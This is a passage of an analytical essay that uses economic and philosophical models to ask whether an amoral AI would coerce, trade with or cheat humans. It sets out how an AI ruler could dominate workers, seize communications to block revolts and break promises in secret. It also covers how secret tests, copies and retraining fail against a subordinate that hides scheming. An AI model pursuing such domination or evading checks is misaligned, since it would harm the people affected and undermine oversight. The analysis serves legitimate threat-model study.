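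The model also casts doubt on the common assumption that people work less well under threat. Coerced workers in the model work harder, which fits the finding of the historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slaves in the American South were highly productive. But an employer coerces a worker more if she becomes more useful to him, so she has reason to avoid learning skills that only he can use, and even to sabotage his equipment. She still has reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere, because they improve her outside option. A coerced Rosa would study welding in general but learn as little as she could about the quirks of this plant's pumps.

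Being scarce doesn't always help workers. Serfdom declined in Western Europe after plague killed a large part of the population, but when populations fell in Eastern Europe, lords tightened it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that scarcity gives employers a reason to use force, because it makes labor more valuable, but also gives workers better places to go. Western serfs could run away to towns, while Eastern towns were few and weak, and Western demand for Eastern crops was high. By the same reasoning, Rosa's rare skills would protect her from an AI only if someone else could hire her. If one AI system ran every employer in her region, those skills might just give it more reason to coerce her.

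### What rulers don't hear

Coerced people also stop telling the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), describes a *dictator's dilemma*. The more people fear a dictator, the less they dare to criticize him, so the less he knows about how much support he has. Wintrobe argues that dictators therefore don't rely on repression alone but also buy loyalty, by paying the groups they depend on more than those groups could get elsewhere.

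Timur Kuran calls the cheering *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can hide a coming revolt from everyone, including the people who will take part. He gives the example of ten citizens who each join a protest once enough others have. One protests regardless. Two will join once 20 percent of the population is protesting, the next six need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent, and the last needs 100. Only one person protests, and the country looks calm. Suppose one of the two who need 20 percent gets slightly angrier and needs only 10. She joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street.

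For an amoral agent, this ignorance matters most when it estimates the chance that people will fight back, because frightened people have the most reason to hide whether they would. An AI that could read everyone's messages would know more than any dictator has, but people who expect to be monitored are careful about what they write. In Kuran's example, even perfect knowledge of what people are doing today would reveal nothing about whether they will fight back. The AI would have to know what each person would do if others fought back first.

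### How much a biased report can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard answer to how much the AI can learn from someone whose goals differ from its own when it can't check what she tells it.

Let $\theta$ be how worn a pump is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Rosa sees $\theta$ and sends a report, and the AI then chooses $y$, how much to slow the pump down. The AI's loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, so it wants the slowdown to match the wear. Rosa's loss is $(y-\theta-b)^2$. She wants the pump slowed a little more, by $b$, because slow pumps seldom break down at night.

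If the AI believed her exact figures, she would add $b$ to each of them. The AI would expect this and subtract it, so she would add more, and no exact figure could be trusted. Vague reports can work. If Rosa can only choose among "light", "moderate" and "heavy" wear, exaggerating means jumping to the next category, and that may slow the pump by far more than she wants. Crawford and Sobel show that $N$ different messages are possible only if

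$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

With a bias of 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so Rosa can send at most three. "Light" then covers wear from 0 to 0.13, "moderate" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "heavy" everything above that. The AI responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The categories hold because Rosa gains nothing by switching reports at a boundary. For a pump at the first boundary, she would like a slowdown of about 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30. "Light" is the narrowest category because Rosa is most believable when she says something against her interest.

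Even three vague messages reduce the AI's average squared error from 0.083, its value without any report, to 0.016. With a bias of 1/4, even two messages fail the test because the left side is exactly 1, so Rosa can't convey any information.

This model includes no threats, and bias doesn't require coercion. A salesman has a bias, and so does a well-paid technician who dislikes night work. Coercion makes feedback worse only if it widens the gap between what the two sides want or involves punishing bad news. If resentment raised Rosa's bias from 1/20 to 1/8, she would have two possible messages instead of three, and the AI's error would more than double, to 0.036. Coercion could also narrow the gap. For example, if the AI made her sleep next to a tank of chlorine, she would report leaks promptly and accurately.

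Punishing bad news can silence someone who has no bias. Suppose Rosa has accidentally cracked a pump's casing. If she keeps quiet, there is a 30 percent chance that the pump bursts and the AI punishes her with a loss of $1,000, so silence costs her $300 on average. If confessing costs her $400, she says nothing, even though she and the AI both want the casing fixed. An amoral agent could let her confess without penalty, since it has none of the anger that might lead a human tyrant to punish her.

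But the AI can't be equally lenient about everything. The $100 penalty that makes Rosa repair pumps carefully also gives her a reason to hide a failed repair. A bonus has the same drawback, since she loses it if she admits that the pump is leaking again. Both incentives work better if the AI can monitor the pump directly, so lowering verification costs also lowers feedback costs.

### Checking the work of machines

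Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate. But the cost of verifying the result stays high, because verification takes human time and some results are slow to appear. The first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As AI agents take on longer and riskier jobs, checking gets expensive, but competition still pushes companies to use the output. Catalini and colleagues conclude that using it unchecked becomes rational for each company, even though hidden errors build up across the economy.

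When people check machines, their time is a bottleneck. Having an AI do the checking removes that bottleneck, but slow results can still delay it. It may take five years to find out whether a new seal lasts five years, however clever the inspector is.

They also sort work into four zones by how hard it is to automate and to verify. They don't discuss coercion, but the zones suggest where an amoral ruler might want human labor and how it might get it:

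| Zone | Automation | Verification | What an amoral ruler might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Use machines |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Use machines and accept hidden errors, or do without |
| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | Force people or pay them, whichever costs less |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Reward people, or do without |

Subordination looks most attractive in the human artisan zone. Suppose Rosa can reach a broken valve that robots can't, and a ten-minute pressure test shows whether she fixed it. The AI needs her and can easily check her work, so it doesn't need her goodwill. Once a robot can reach the valve, the job moves into the safe industrial zone, and the AI has no reason to force her to work or to pay her.

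To build that robot, the AI may need what Rosa knows. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts who turn their experience into training data help train their own replacements. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". A free expert may do it anyway if the price is high enough. A coerced expert who suspects they will be replaced has a strong reason to leave things out, and the AI can't easily tell what is missing. Automating junior jobs also removes the practice through which people become experts, so a ruler that still relied on human inspectors would gradually run short of them.

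### Copying, testing and retraining

Unlike a slave owner, a ruler with full access to an artificial subordinate could record everything the subordinate does, run copies of it on the same problem, restore an earlier version, or retrain it. Copies may also be easy to coordinate. If one task in twenty is a secret test, a subordinate that cheats on every task has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 100 tasks undetected.

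Inspectors can measure a program's failure rate much faster by running many copies of it. To be 95 percent confident that a worker botches fewer than one repair in a thousand, an inspector needs to see about 3,000 repairs in a row without a failure. At three repairs a day, Rosa would take nearly three years to do that many. Thousands of copies of a program could do 3,000 simulated repairs in an afternoon, though the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

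Retraining goes further, because it can change what the subordinate wants. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, it can reduce the bias $b$ to zero, and a subordinate that shares its master's goals has no reason to slack off or distort its reports. Many of the disadvantages of ruling people would then disappear when ruling machines. The master would still dominate the subordinate but would have little need for threats.

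These methods have limits, however. Secret tests work only while the subordinate can't tell them from real tasks. Steven Byrnes worries that training against signs of scheming teaches a model to hide them, and that worry applies just as much when the trainer is another AI. The master still has to check whether retraining worked, and a subordinate with something to hide would try to make it seem successful. The master also can't rewind or retrain an AI system that runs on somebody else's computers, and may have to bargain with such a system much as it would with a person.

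Using more machines as inspectors helps less than it seems to. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. If three inspectors each miss one flaw in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three would miss the same flaw only one time in a thousand. If they are copies that always overlook the same things, they would still miss one in ten, and their agreement would look reassuring. An AI ruler that used copies of itself as inspectors would have an extreme form of this problem. Inspectors of a different design would catch more but would be more likely to have goals of their own.

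### Work that stays hard to check

Some work is easy to check, no matter who does it. A pump either holds pressure or leaks, and a computer can check a fully formal mathematical proof line by line. Advice about a flood that comes once a century is much harder to judge, because even terrible advice will probably look fine for decades. Long projects are also hard to judge, because many other things will have influenced the results by the time they are in.

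Other jobs have a result that is easy to measure but isn't quite what the master wanted. Catalini and colleagues call output that scores well but defeats the purpose "counterfeit utility", as when Rosa stops a leak alarm by disconnecting it. A ruler also can't observe loyalty, only obedience. A subordinate that means to rebel when it gets the chance will behave well until then, so a clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. This applies to machines as well as palace guards, unless the ruler can read the machine's goals directly.

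Trading partners cheat too, so none of this automatically favors trade. A contractor can use cheap bolts, and a supplier can lie about what is in a drum. In the invented figures for the chemical plant, trade was worth 60 because paid repairs needed no checking. If checking them cost 6, trade would be worth 54, slightly less than subordination with expensive checks is worth before subtracting the cost of seizing control. The AI has to compare the cost of checking a captive with the cost of checking a contractor, and either could be higher.

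A ruler can search a captive's workshop at any time, while a contractor can refuse to open the books. But a contractor who expects more orders has something to lose by cheating, and a captive may have much less. If the job is replacing a seal, their work would be about equally easy to check, since the AI runs the same pressure test either way. When deciding whether to rebuild the whole plant, the AI may do better to ask an engineer who will get next year's contract only if this year's advice turns out well.

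## The costs of coordinating many agents

Even if the AI agent at the chemical plant could check every bolt, it would still have to decide who tightens which one and when, and fit the repairs around deliveries, the power supply and the cleaning crew. *Coordination costs* are the resources used to make the actions of many agents fit together, including messages, planning time and the work wasted when two crews turn up for the same job. An agent that could control thousands of others has to consider whether it would direct them better than they could coordinate themselves by buying and selling.

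### What a planner doesn't know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could ever have the information needed to run a whole economy efficiently. He was replying to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a planner with enough information could do it. Hayek meant knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might supply. Rosa, the plant's technician, has the same kind of knowledge if she can tell from a rattle which pump will fail next. Reporting statistics to the planner helps less than one might expect, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences are often what matters. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the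 "man on the spot".

That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though few of them know about the mine and nobody has ordered them to.

Hayek's argument is strongest where local facts change quickly and are hard to pass on. An AI with a sensor on every pump would have less trouble collecting such facts than a ministry in 1945, at least when sensors can detect them. It would have more trouble learning facts that only coerced people know, since they have reasons to withhold them.

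### Why firms give orders anyway

Companies are small planned economies. A worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because the price of labor has risen there. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained this by arguing that using a market also has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each job. She also has to specify in advance what she will want, but the manager of a chemical plant, for example, can't know in January which pump will break in June. It is cheaper to sign one contract in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and to settle the details later.

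Managing gets harder as a firm grows, which is why one giant firm doesn't run everything. Each extra job costs more to organize, and the manager makes more mistakes about where to put people and machines. In Coase's account, a firm stops growing when directing one more job costs as much as buying it from outside. Suppose arranging a job by contract costs the AI 6, and directing the $n$th worker costs $n/10$. The AI should direct 60 workers and contract out the remaining jobs.

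Coase's account explains command but not domination. The employee he describes obeys within limits and can leave, and he remarks that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery. An amoral agent that wants the savings from giving orders can get them by hiring people. It needs another reason to use force, such as saving on wages. Coase also observes that if bosses wanted control for its own sake, they would pay for it, but most are paid to direct. An agent that doesn't care about rank wouldn't pay for control.

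One of his footnotes cites a historical case from the economist Maurice Dobb. When bonded labor declined in Russia, factories that had worked "under the whip of the overseer" lost their purpose, and production went back to people's homes. Factories became worthwhile again when power machinery arrived after 1846. In this case, at least, force had kept workers in an arrangement that made little economic sense without it.

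### Ruling without directing

Wentworth, whose *Three Notions of “Power”* treats dominance as a simple trick that capable agents would seldom need, also argues that hierarchies scale badly. Prices automatically carry information and incentives to the people who need them, but a chain of command doesn't. Everything has to go through the top, so even fairly small companies get stuck waiting for the attention of a few executives. Markets, by contrast, scale well if the work divides into standard parts that a buyer can check. A plant can buy pump seals from anyone, but rebuilding the plant while it is running is much harder to split up because every job depends on the others.

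A sufficiently capable AI at the top of a hierarchy might be able to keep track of everything below it. Wentworth answers that such an AI would have no use for a hierarchy, because it could do all the work itself. That seems to overlook physical labor, because an AI that is short of robots might know exactly what it wants done and still need a few thousand workers to do it.

Even if hierarchies do scale badly, that gives an amoral agent a reason to issue fewer orders, but not necessarily to give up unchecked power, because it could dominate people without managing them. Wentworth himself suggests that a government that wanted only resources might enforce property rights and contracts, collect moderate taxes and leave the rest to markets. If nobody could check this government, its subjects would be dominated in Pettit's sense even if they never received an order about their work.

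### Does AI favor the center?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local know-how into data that someone can send to headquarters, and lets headquarters process much more data. An early example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

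A center needs only $n$ links to direct $n$ agents, while $n$ agents that all deal with each other directly need $n(n-1)$. For 100 agents, that is 100 links against 9,900. But this comparison overstates the center's advantage, because the tin buyers in Hayek's example look at a price instead of talking to every other buyer.

Their model compares central with local ownership of $N$ sites, each with its own manager. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by $\lambda$. Without headquarters, the manager can still get a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncoordinated value. Headquarters can keep track of only $K$ sites. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

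$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 sites and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a headquarters that can follow only 20 sites needs a $\lambda$ of about 7.6 to justify central control, while one that can follow all 100 needs about 1.5. If a machine lets headquarters follow every site, much weaker coordination is therefore enough to justify central control.

However, this model describes voluntary organization, in which the parties choose the ownership arrangement together and then share the proceeds. A café manager who owns her ovens has a good reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because she could use that knowledge even if she fell out with the chain. A conqueror who took the ovens would weaken that reason. The model also rules out alliances between managers, which a conqueror would have to worry about.

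Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also transfer know-how from headquarters to local owners. A restaurant owner with a good AI might no longer need the franchise's expertise in marketing and supply chains, or the franchise itself. This would help the people an amoral agent might want to control by improving what they can do without that agent. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many people have access to capable AI.

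### An organization made of copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people, largely because people want different things. They hide information, compete for promotion and need auditors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. If every worker were a copy of one AGI with the same values, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of a single AGI shouldn't run an entire economy.

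An organization of copies that share an agent's goal can be perfectly obedient without any domination. The copies would carry out the agent's plan anyway, so the power to force them would add nothing. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, notes that an AI with loyal parts would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

But copies are this loyal only if their goal doesn't refer to themselves. Two agents that each want *their own* reward counter to go up are rivals, even if they run the same program. Copies might also diverge as they learn different things.

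Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that agents with shared values can still have different information. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Dai answered that a company with fully loyal workers could run each division like a separate business, with a chief executive who stepped in only where divisions could gain by working together. Shah came to think that conflicting interests were the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that agents with identical values could still coordinate poorly.

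Others expect the information problem to disappear as well. According to *What fully automated firms will look like*, AI copies could pass everything they know from the bottom of the organization to the top without losing any detail. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* suggests that AIs able to merge and share what they have learned might not need prices or contracts. They might well do without contracts, but a million copies would probably still use internal prices, though none of them would profit from these. Hayek pointed out that even a single mind that knew all the facts would have to give each scarce resource a number for its value, or it would have to rethink the whole plan after every small change.

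Present-day teams of AI agents also provide some evidence, since they make mistakes together even when their interests don't clash. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an error amplification factor, which compares a team's error rate with a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, and offers a simple model of the difference. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each has a 5 percent chance of error, and one error ruins the job. The job fails 40 percent of the time. If a coordinator catches and corrects four errors in five, it fails about 10 percent of the time. The comparison with a single agent is a little unfair to teams, since one agent doing all ten parts could also make ten mistakes. Still, the model shows that a central coordinator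 can help catch errors, and loyal copies would accept correction without threats.

### Obedient agents that get in each other's way

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, explain formally why obedience isn't enough. In a *delegation game*, each person (the principal) hands decisions to one agent, and the agents then deal with each other. A *control* failure happens when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants. A *cooperation* failure happens when the agents work badly together, even if each serves its principal faithfully. Either failure can come from conflicting preferences or lack of ability.

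In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The autobahn is better, but sharing a road causes congestion. The first number in each cell is the first car's payoff:

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars want, so control is perfect. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, for a total payoff of 6. The total would be 8 if one went to the beach instead. Trade could fix this if the car on the autobahn paid 2 to the other, leaving each with 4. Command could also fix it, if a ruler who collected both payoffs sent one car to the beach. Either is worth arranging only if doing so uses up less than the 2 it adds to the total.

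A ruler who only told each car to maximize its own score would get 6, however obedient the cars were. Threats can make each subordinate follow orders, but someone still has to work out orders that fit together. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far greater. In some games, perfectly controlled agents miss out on nearly everything they could have gained, even when their preferences are almost the same.

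Suppose the two cars in the example are driven by identical copies that both want the highest total but can't communicate or agree on which of them is "first". Their best strategy is for each to take the autobahn 80 percent of the time, which gives an average total of 6.4, better than the selfish result but well short of 8. If each can see both cars' serial numbers, the car with the lower number can take the autobahn, and they get 8 every time. So Shah is right that a problem remains when values are identical, and Dai may be right that it is often easy to solve.

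### When the dominated combine

Agents with other goals can also coordinate against whoever rules them. Suppose the AI gains 0.6 more from each of 100 technicians by controlling them than by paying them, or 60 in all. A robot guard costs 1 and can stop one rebel. If the technicians can only talk within crews of five, and no two crews rebel at once, the AI needs five guards and ends up 55 better off than if it had paid the technicians. If all 100 can act together, it needs 100 guards and ends up 40 worse off. So even though each technician is equally strong in both cases, domination is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 can act together.

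A revolt may not start even if everyone wants one. Suppose it takes 30 people to overcome the guards. A technician gains 10 by joining a revolt that succeeds, loses 40 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying home. She should join only if she is at least 80 percent sure that 29 or more others will. If everyone puts the chance at 50 percent, all hundred stay home.

AI could change this. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines 10,000 residents with personal AI agents. When the agents learn that a factory plans to pollute more, they form a bargaining coalition in a nanosecond. Rosa's agent could do something similar by signing a pact that takes effect only when 30 technicians have signed. Signing would carry almost no risk, because nobody would have to act alone.

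But Krier assumes a state that enforces contracts, and the technicians would need a network that their ruler couldn't read. An AI that ran the network could block the pact, or forge 29 signatures to find out who would add the thirtieth. It would have good reason to take control of communications before it tried to control anyone's work. An AI guarded by loyal copies would also be safe from soldiers changing sides, which has brought down human rulers.

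### Near-equals and a runaway leader

Suppose now that the AI has serious rivals. It has a strength of 10 and faces three other AI systems with a strength of 8 each, and strengths add up when agents join forces. It could beat any one of them alone, but any two together have a strength of 16. If it attacks one, the other two have a reason to help if they expect to be attacked next. With a strength of 20, the AI could beat two but not all three, so it might offer one of them something to stay out of the fight. With a strength above 24, it could beat all three together, however well they coordinated.

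An agent among near-equals has to care about alliances and its reputation for aggression, even if it cares about nobody's welfare. An agent stronger than all the others combined is restrained only by what it would lose in fighting and what others can offer it. The strongest agent may still be weaker than the others combined, and arguments about a single superintelligence sometimes leave out this possibility.

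Differences in coordination costs could let one of several nearly equal systems pull ahead. If four systems start with equal strength, and one made up of loyal copies doubles its strength every four months while the others take six, it will be stronger than the other three combined after about 19 months. Dai quotes a similar worry from Carl Shulman about organizations of software copies of human brains. If such economies doubled in weeks, a nation with a productivity advantage could quickly get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. Rivals might prevent this by copying the leader's methods or pooling their resources. Goldfarb's point about the spread of AI is also relevant.

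### Exchange, command or copies

Coordination costs favor exchange when jobs divide into parts that a buyer can check and the important facts are local and change quickly. They favor command when jobs depend closely on one another and the center can get the information it needs. Physical distance makes command harder even if every agent is a machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signals to Mars take minutes, so landers and rovers have to make their own decisions.

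Whether the agent hires workers or forces them to work is a separate choice from how many it directs. In the example with contracts that cost 6, the AI directs 60 workers either way, if force leaves the cost of directing them unchanged. Force saves wages but requires guards, so it is attractive when the workers can't organize, have nowhere else to go and have no strong ally.

The AI could also use copies instead of outside contracts or workers it directs. Suppose a copy costs 3 more to run than a person costs to employ, and 0.5 to coordinate. At a total of 3.5, copies are cheaper than every outside contract and all but the first 35 workers the AI directs. If Shah is right about information and coordinating a copy costs 3.5, the total is 6.5 and copies replace nobody. The AI's choice can depend on how much information copies have to share with each other and how expensive their hardware is.

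An AI that has replaced people with copies of itself has less reason to keep those people safe. Rosa's knowledge of the rattling pump protects her only until a sensor can detect the rattle. Until then, the AI may do best to trade for her help, provided each can rely on the other to keep the bargain.

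## Whether self-interest is enough to keep bargains with weaker agents

Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant promises to pay Rosa $500 on Friday for repairing a pump on Monday. By Friday the pump works, and the agent has other uses for the money. Because the agent is amoral, it will pay only if it would lose something worth more by keeping the money, and Rosa may not be able to make it lose much.

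### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gives this problem to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one is unjust, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable. He asks why people who have to look after themselves should keep a covenant when they would gain by breaking it. He thinks the case for breaking it is strongest when the prize, such as a kingdom, is so great that the winner no longer has to fear what other people can do.

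Hobbes replies that breaking a covenant is irrational if the other side has already done its part, as Rosa has, or if some power can force both sides to comply. He first insists that we judge a choice by what the person could foresee, even if it happened to turn out well. Suppose a man who breaks a covenant has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200. Most people who try this once come out ahead, but the average result is a loss of 11.

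According to Hobbes, the loss is so large because nobody can survive without allies where there is no government. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Allies would then accept him only by mistake, and he can't count on other people's mistakes. Hobbes argues similarly that an attempt to seize a throne will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, it teaches others to do the same to the new king.

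This reply depends on other people finding out, since a secret breach doesn't show them that the breaker is untrustworthy. It also depends on the breaker needing them. Hobbes could assume this because he thought people were roughly equal. Earlier in *Leviathan*, he observes that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. That is much less true of an AI with backups on three continents. The Foole hopes for a gain that would free him from everyone else's power, which is close to what people fear a superintelligence could win. Hobbes's main answer, that nobody can reasonably expect to win this, may not hold for a capable enough machine.

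### Being trustworthy and seeming so

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier rebuilt Hobbes's reply around what others can tell about an agent before they deal with it. He contrasts a *straightforward maximizer*, which breaks a promise whenever it would gain by doing so, with a *constrained maximizer*, which keeps fair bargains with anyone it expects to keep them too, even if it could gain by cheating. As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximizer because this brings the highest payoffs an agent can practically get from others who share the disposition.

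The standard test case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, so two straightforward maximizers get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

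Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate 80 percent of the time, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, 20 percent of the time it wrongly trusts the other and gets nothing. On average, the constrained maximizers get 1.7 and the straightforward ones 1.4. If the constrained maximizers make this mistake 40 percent of the time, they get 1.6 and the straightforward ones 1.8, so constrained maximizers do better here only if they are fairly good at recognizing straightforward ones.

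A self-interested agent would do better still to appear trustworthy without being so. Parfit (2001) raises this objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* and reports Gauthier's answer that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. Parfit replies that this shows, at most, that people benefit from being trustworthy while they are negotiating. Some promises can be broken secretly and quickly, and a person would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break them.

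Parfit also argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two castaways, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the second man to let them both die over a coconut, even if it was sensible to become someone who ignores threats.

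Whether an AI would acquire and retain a disposition to keep its promises matters more for predicting its behavior than whether keeping them counts as rational. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) argues that Gauthier never specifies how agents would come to constrain themselves. This is easier to imagine for software, since developers could train the disposition in, or an agent could rewrite itself to have it. But an agent that can rewrite itself could also remove the disposition later. If it became unable to cheat, it would have an ethical commitment and so would no longer be amoral.

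An agent's translucency also depends on who is observing it. Another AI might be able to inspect the plant agent's code and predict whether it will keep its word, while Rosa has to rely on what it tells her. So an amoral agent could have good reason to be honest with other machines and to cheat people. If Rosa had nothing to offer, even a constrained maximizer would have no bargain with her to keep.

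### Bargains that repeat

If the AI will need Rosa again next month, it may have reason to pay her even if she can't read its intentions. Suppose they play the same prisoner's dilemma every month, and Rosa never cooperates again after one broken promise. The AI gets $R$ each month they both cooperate, $T$ in the month it cheats, and $P$ each month after cooperation ends. It values a payoff at a fraction $\delta$, its *discount factor*, of the same payoff a month earlier.

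Keeping the bargain forever is worth $R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots$, which adds up to $R/(1-\delta)$. Cheating is worth $T$ now and $P$ in every later month. The AI keeps its promises if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the threshold is 0.5, so an AI that values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's will keep the bargain.

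But this assumes that the AI would lose a lot without Rosa's cooperation. Suppose the AI has other technicians and some robots, so that without her it still gets 2.8 a month. The threshold rises to 2 divided by 2.2, or about 0.91. The AI has to be much more patient to keep the bargain, because breaking it would gain 2 today and lose only 0.2 a month.

$\delta$ also depends on how likely the bargain is to remain useful. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that a new robot will make Rosa's help unnecessary, even a perfectly patient AI has a discount factor of 0.9. Keeping the bargain is then worth 30 to the AI and cheating is worth 30.2, so it cheats. If the AI knows when the robot will arrive, the bargain may fail sooner. The AI has no reason to pay Rosa for the last month's work, so she has no reason to do it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and the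 same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

The AI also has more reason to cheat if it can do so secretly. In the earlier case where losing Rosa leaves it with only 1 a month, suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and she notices a broken promise with probability $q$. By cheating once, the AI gains 2 and loses $18q$ on average, so it should cheat if she would notice less than one time in nine. A broken promise about pay is hard to hide, but the AI might be able to hide one about what the plant puts in her water.

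Rosa's threat to stop working also has to be believable. In a prisoner's dilemma it is, because anyone whose partner always cheats does better by cheating too. But Rosa may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI pays her only half of what it promised and she can't find another job, she does better to keep working than to quit, so the AI can go on paying her half.

### What other partners will think

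Even if Rosa can't do much to the AI, other people may refuse to deal with it once they hear that it cheated her. Suppose that nine other technicians also stop cooperating, and that the AI loses 0.2 a month for each. It now loses 2 a month in total by cheating Rosa, as much as when she was indispensable on her own, and the threshold falls back to 0.5. Reputation can therefore protect weak partners whose own retaliation would be too mild to deter cheating.

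Reputation protects a single technician better than it protects technicians as a group, because the protection fails if the AI breaks its promises to all ten on the same day. The AI then gains 20 at once and still loses 2 a month, which puts the threshold back at 0.91.

A stronger third party could change this. Suppose another AI supplies the plant with electricity, and cutting it off would cost the plant far more than 2 a month. If the supplier is amoral, its decision will depend on whether an agent that cheats technicians is likely to cheat the supplier too. If the plant's AI has always kept its bargains with partners who can hurt it and broken them only with those who can't, the supplier has little reason to worry and might even expect a share of the gains.

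Hobbes mentions writers who made a similar exception, holding that people should keep their agreements with everyone except heretics. He calls this unreasonable, because any fault bad enough to excuse breaking an agreement should have been bad enough to stop anyone from making it. His argument may show that the exception is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that people who cheated heretics lost any allies.

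Reputation protects weaker agents better when third parties can't tell why an agent broke its word. If the supplier doesn't know whether the AI cheated Rosa because she was weak or because it cheats whenever it can, the supplier has a reason to demand payment in advance. The supplier also has a reason to care about the cheating if it might be in Rosa's position one day.

### Creatures who can't make their resentment felt

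Rosa's retaliation also might not hurt the AI. If it gets 3 a month with or without her, the threshold in the formula is 1, and no agent that discounts the future even slightly will keep its promises to her. David Hume described this situation in *Of Justice* (1751). He argues that rules of justice exist only because they are useful, and imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". In Hume's view, people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but would have no duties of justice to them. The creatures would own things only with people's permission, and would have to give up whatever people wanted.

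Hume says that only compassion and kindness would limit people's power over rational creatures much weaker than themselves. An amoral AI would have neither, so if humans were ever that weak compared with it, their only protection would be that they were useful to it or not worth the trouble. *Hume on Resentment* notes that the creatures are rational enough to obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position. Unlike a jellyfish, they might be worth subordinating, because these abilities make them better servants than most animals.

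Hume adds some real cases, and thinks humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans, he writes, imagined themselves so far above the "Indians" that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. In many nations, men had also reduced women to something like slavery, and were strong enough to keep them there as long as the men stuck together. But Hume thought women could commonly use charm and persuasion to break up this alliance and gain a share of men's rights. Even if his explanation is wrong, weakness matters less when the strong are divided. Humans might be far weaker than all AI systems combined and still be useful allies to one system competing with the rest.

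Unlike Hume's creatures, people today run the power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on, and they can join forces against a system that mistreats them. As long as this lasts, self-interest gives an AI good reason to deal fairly with people. Hume's passage is about what happens afterwards, when "no inconvenience ever results" from using one's power.

### What a much weaker partner can still sell

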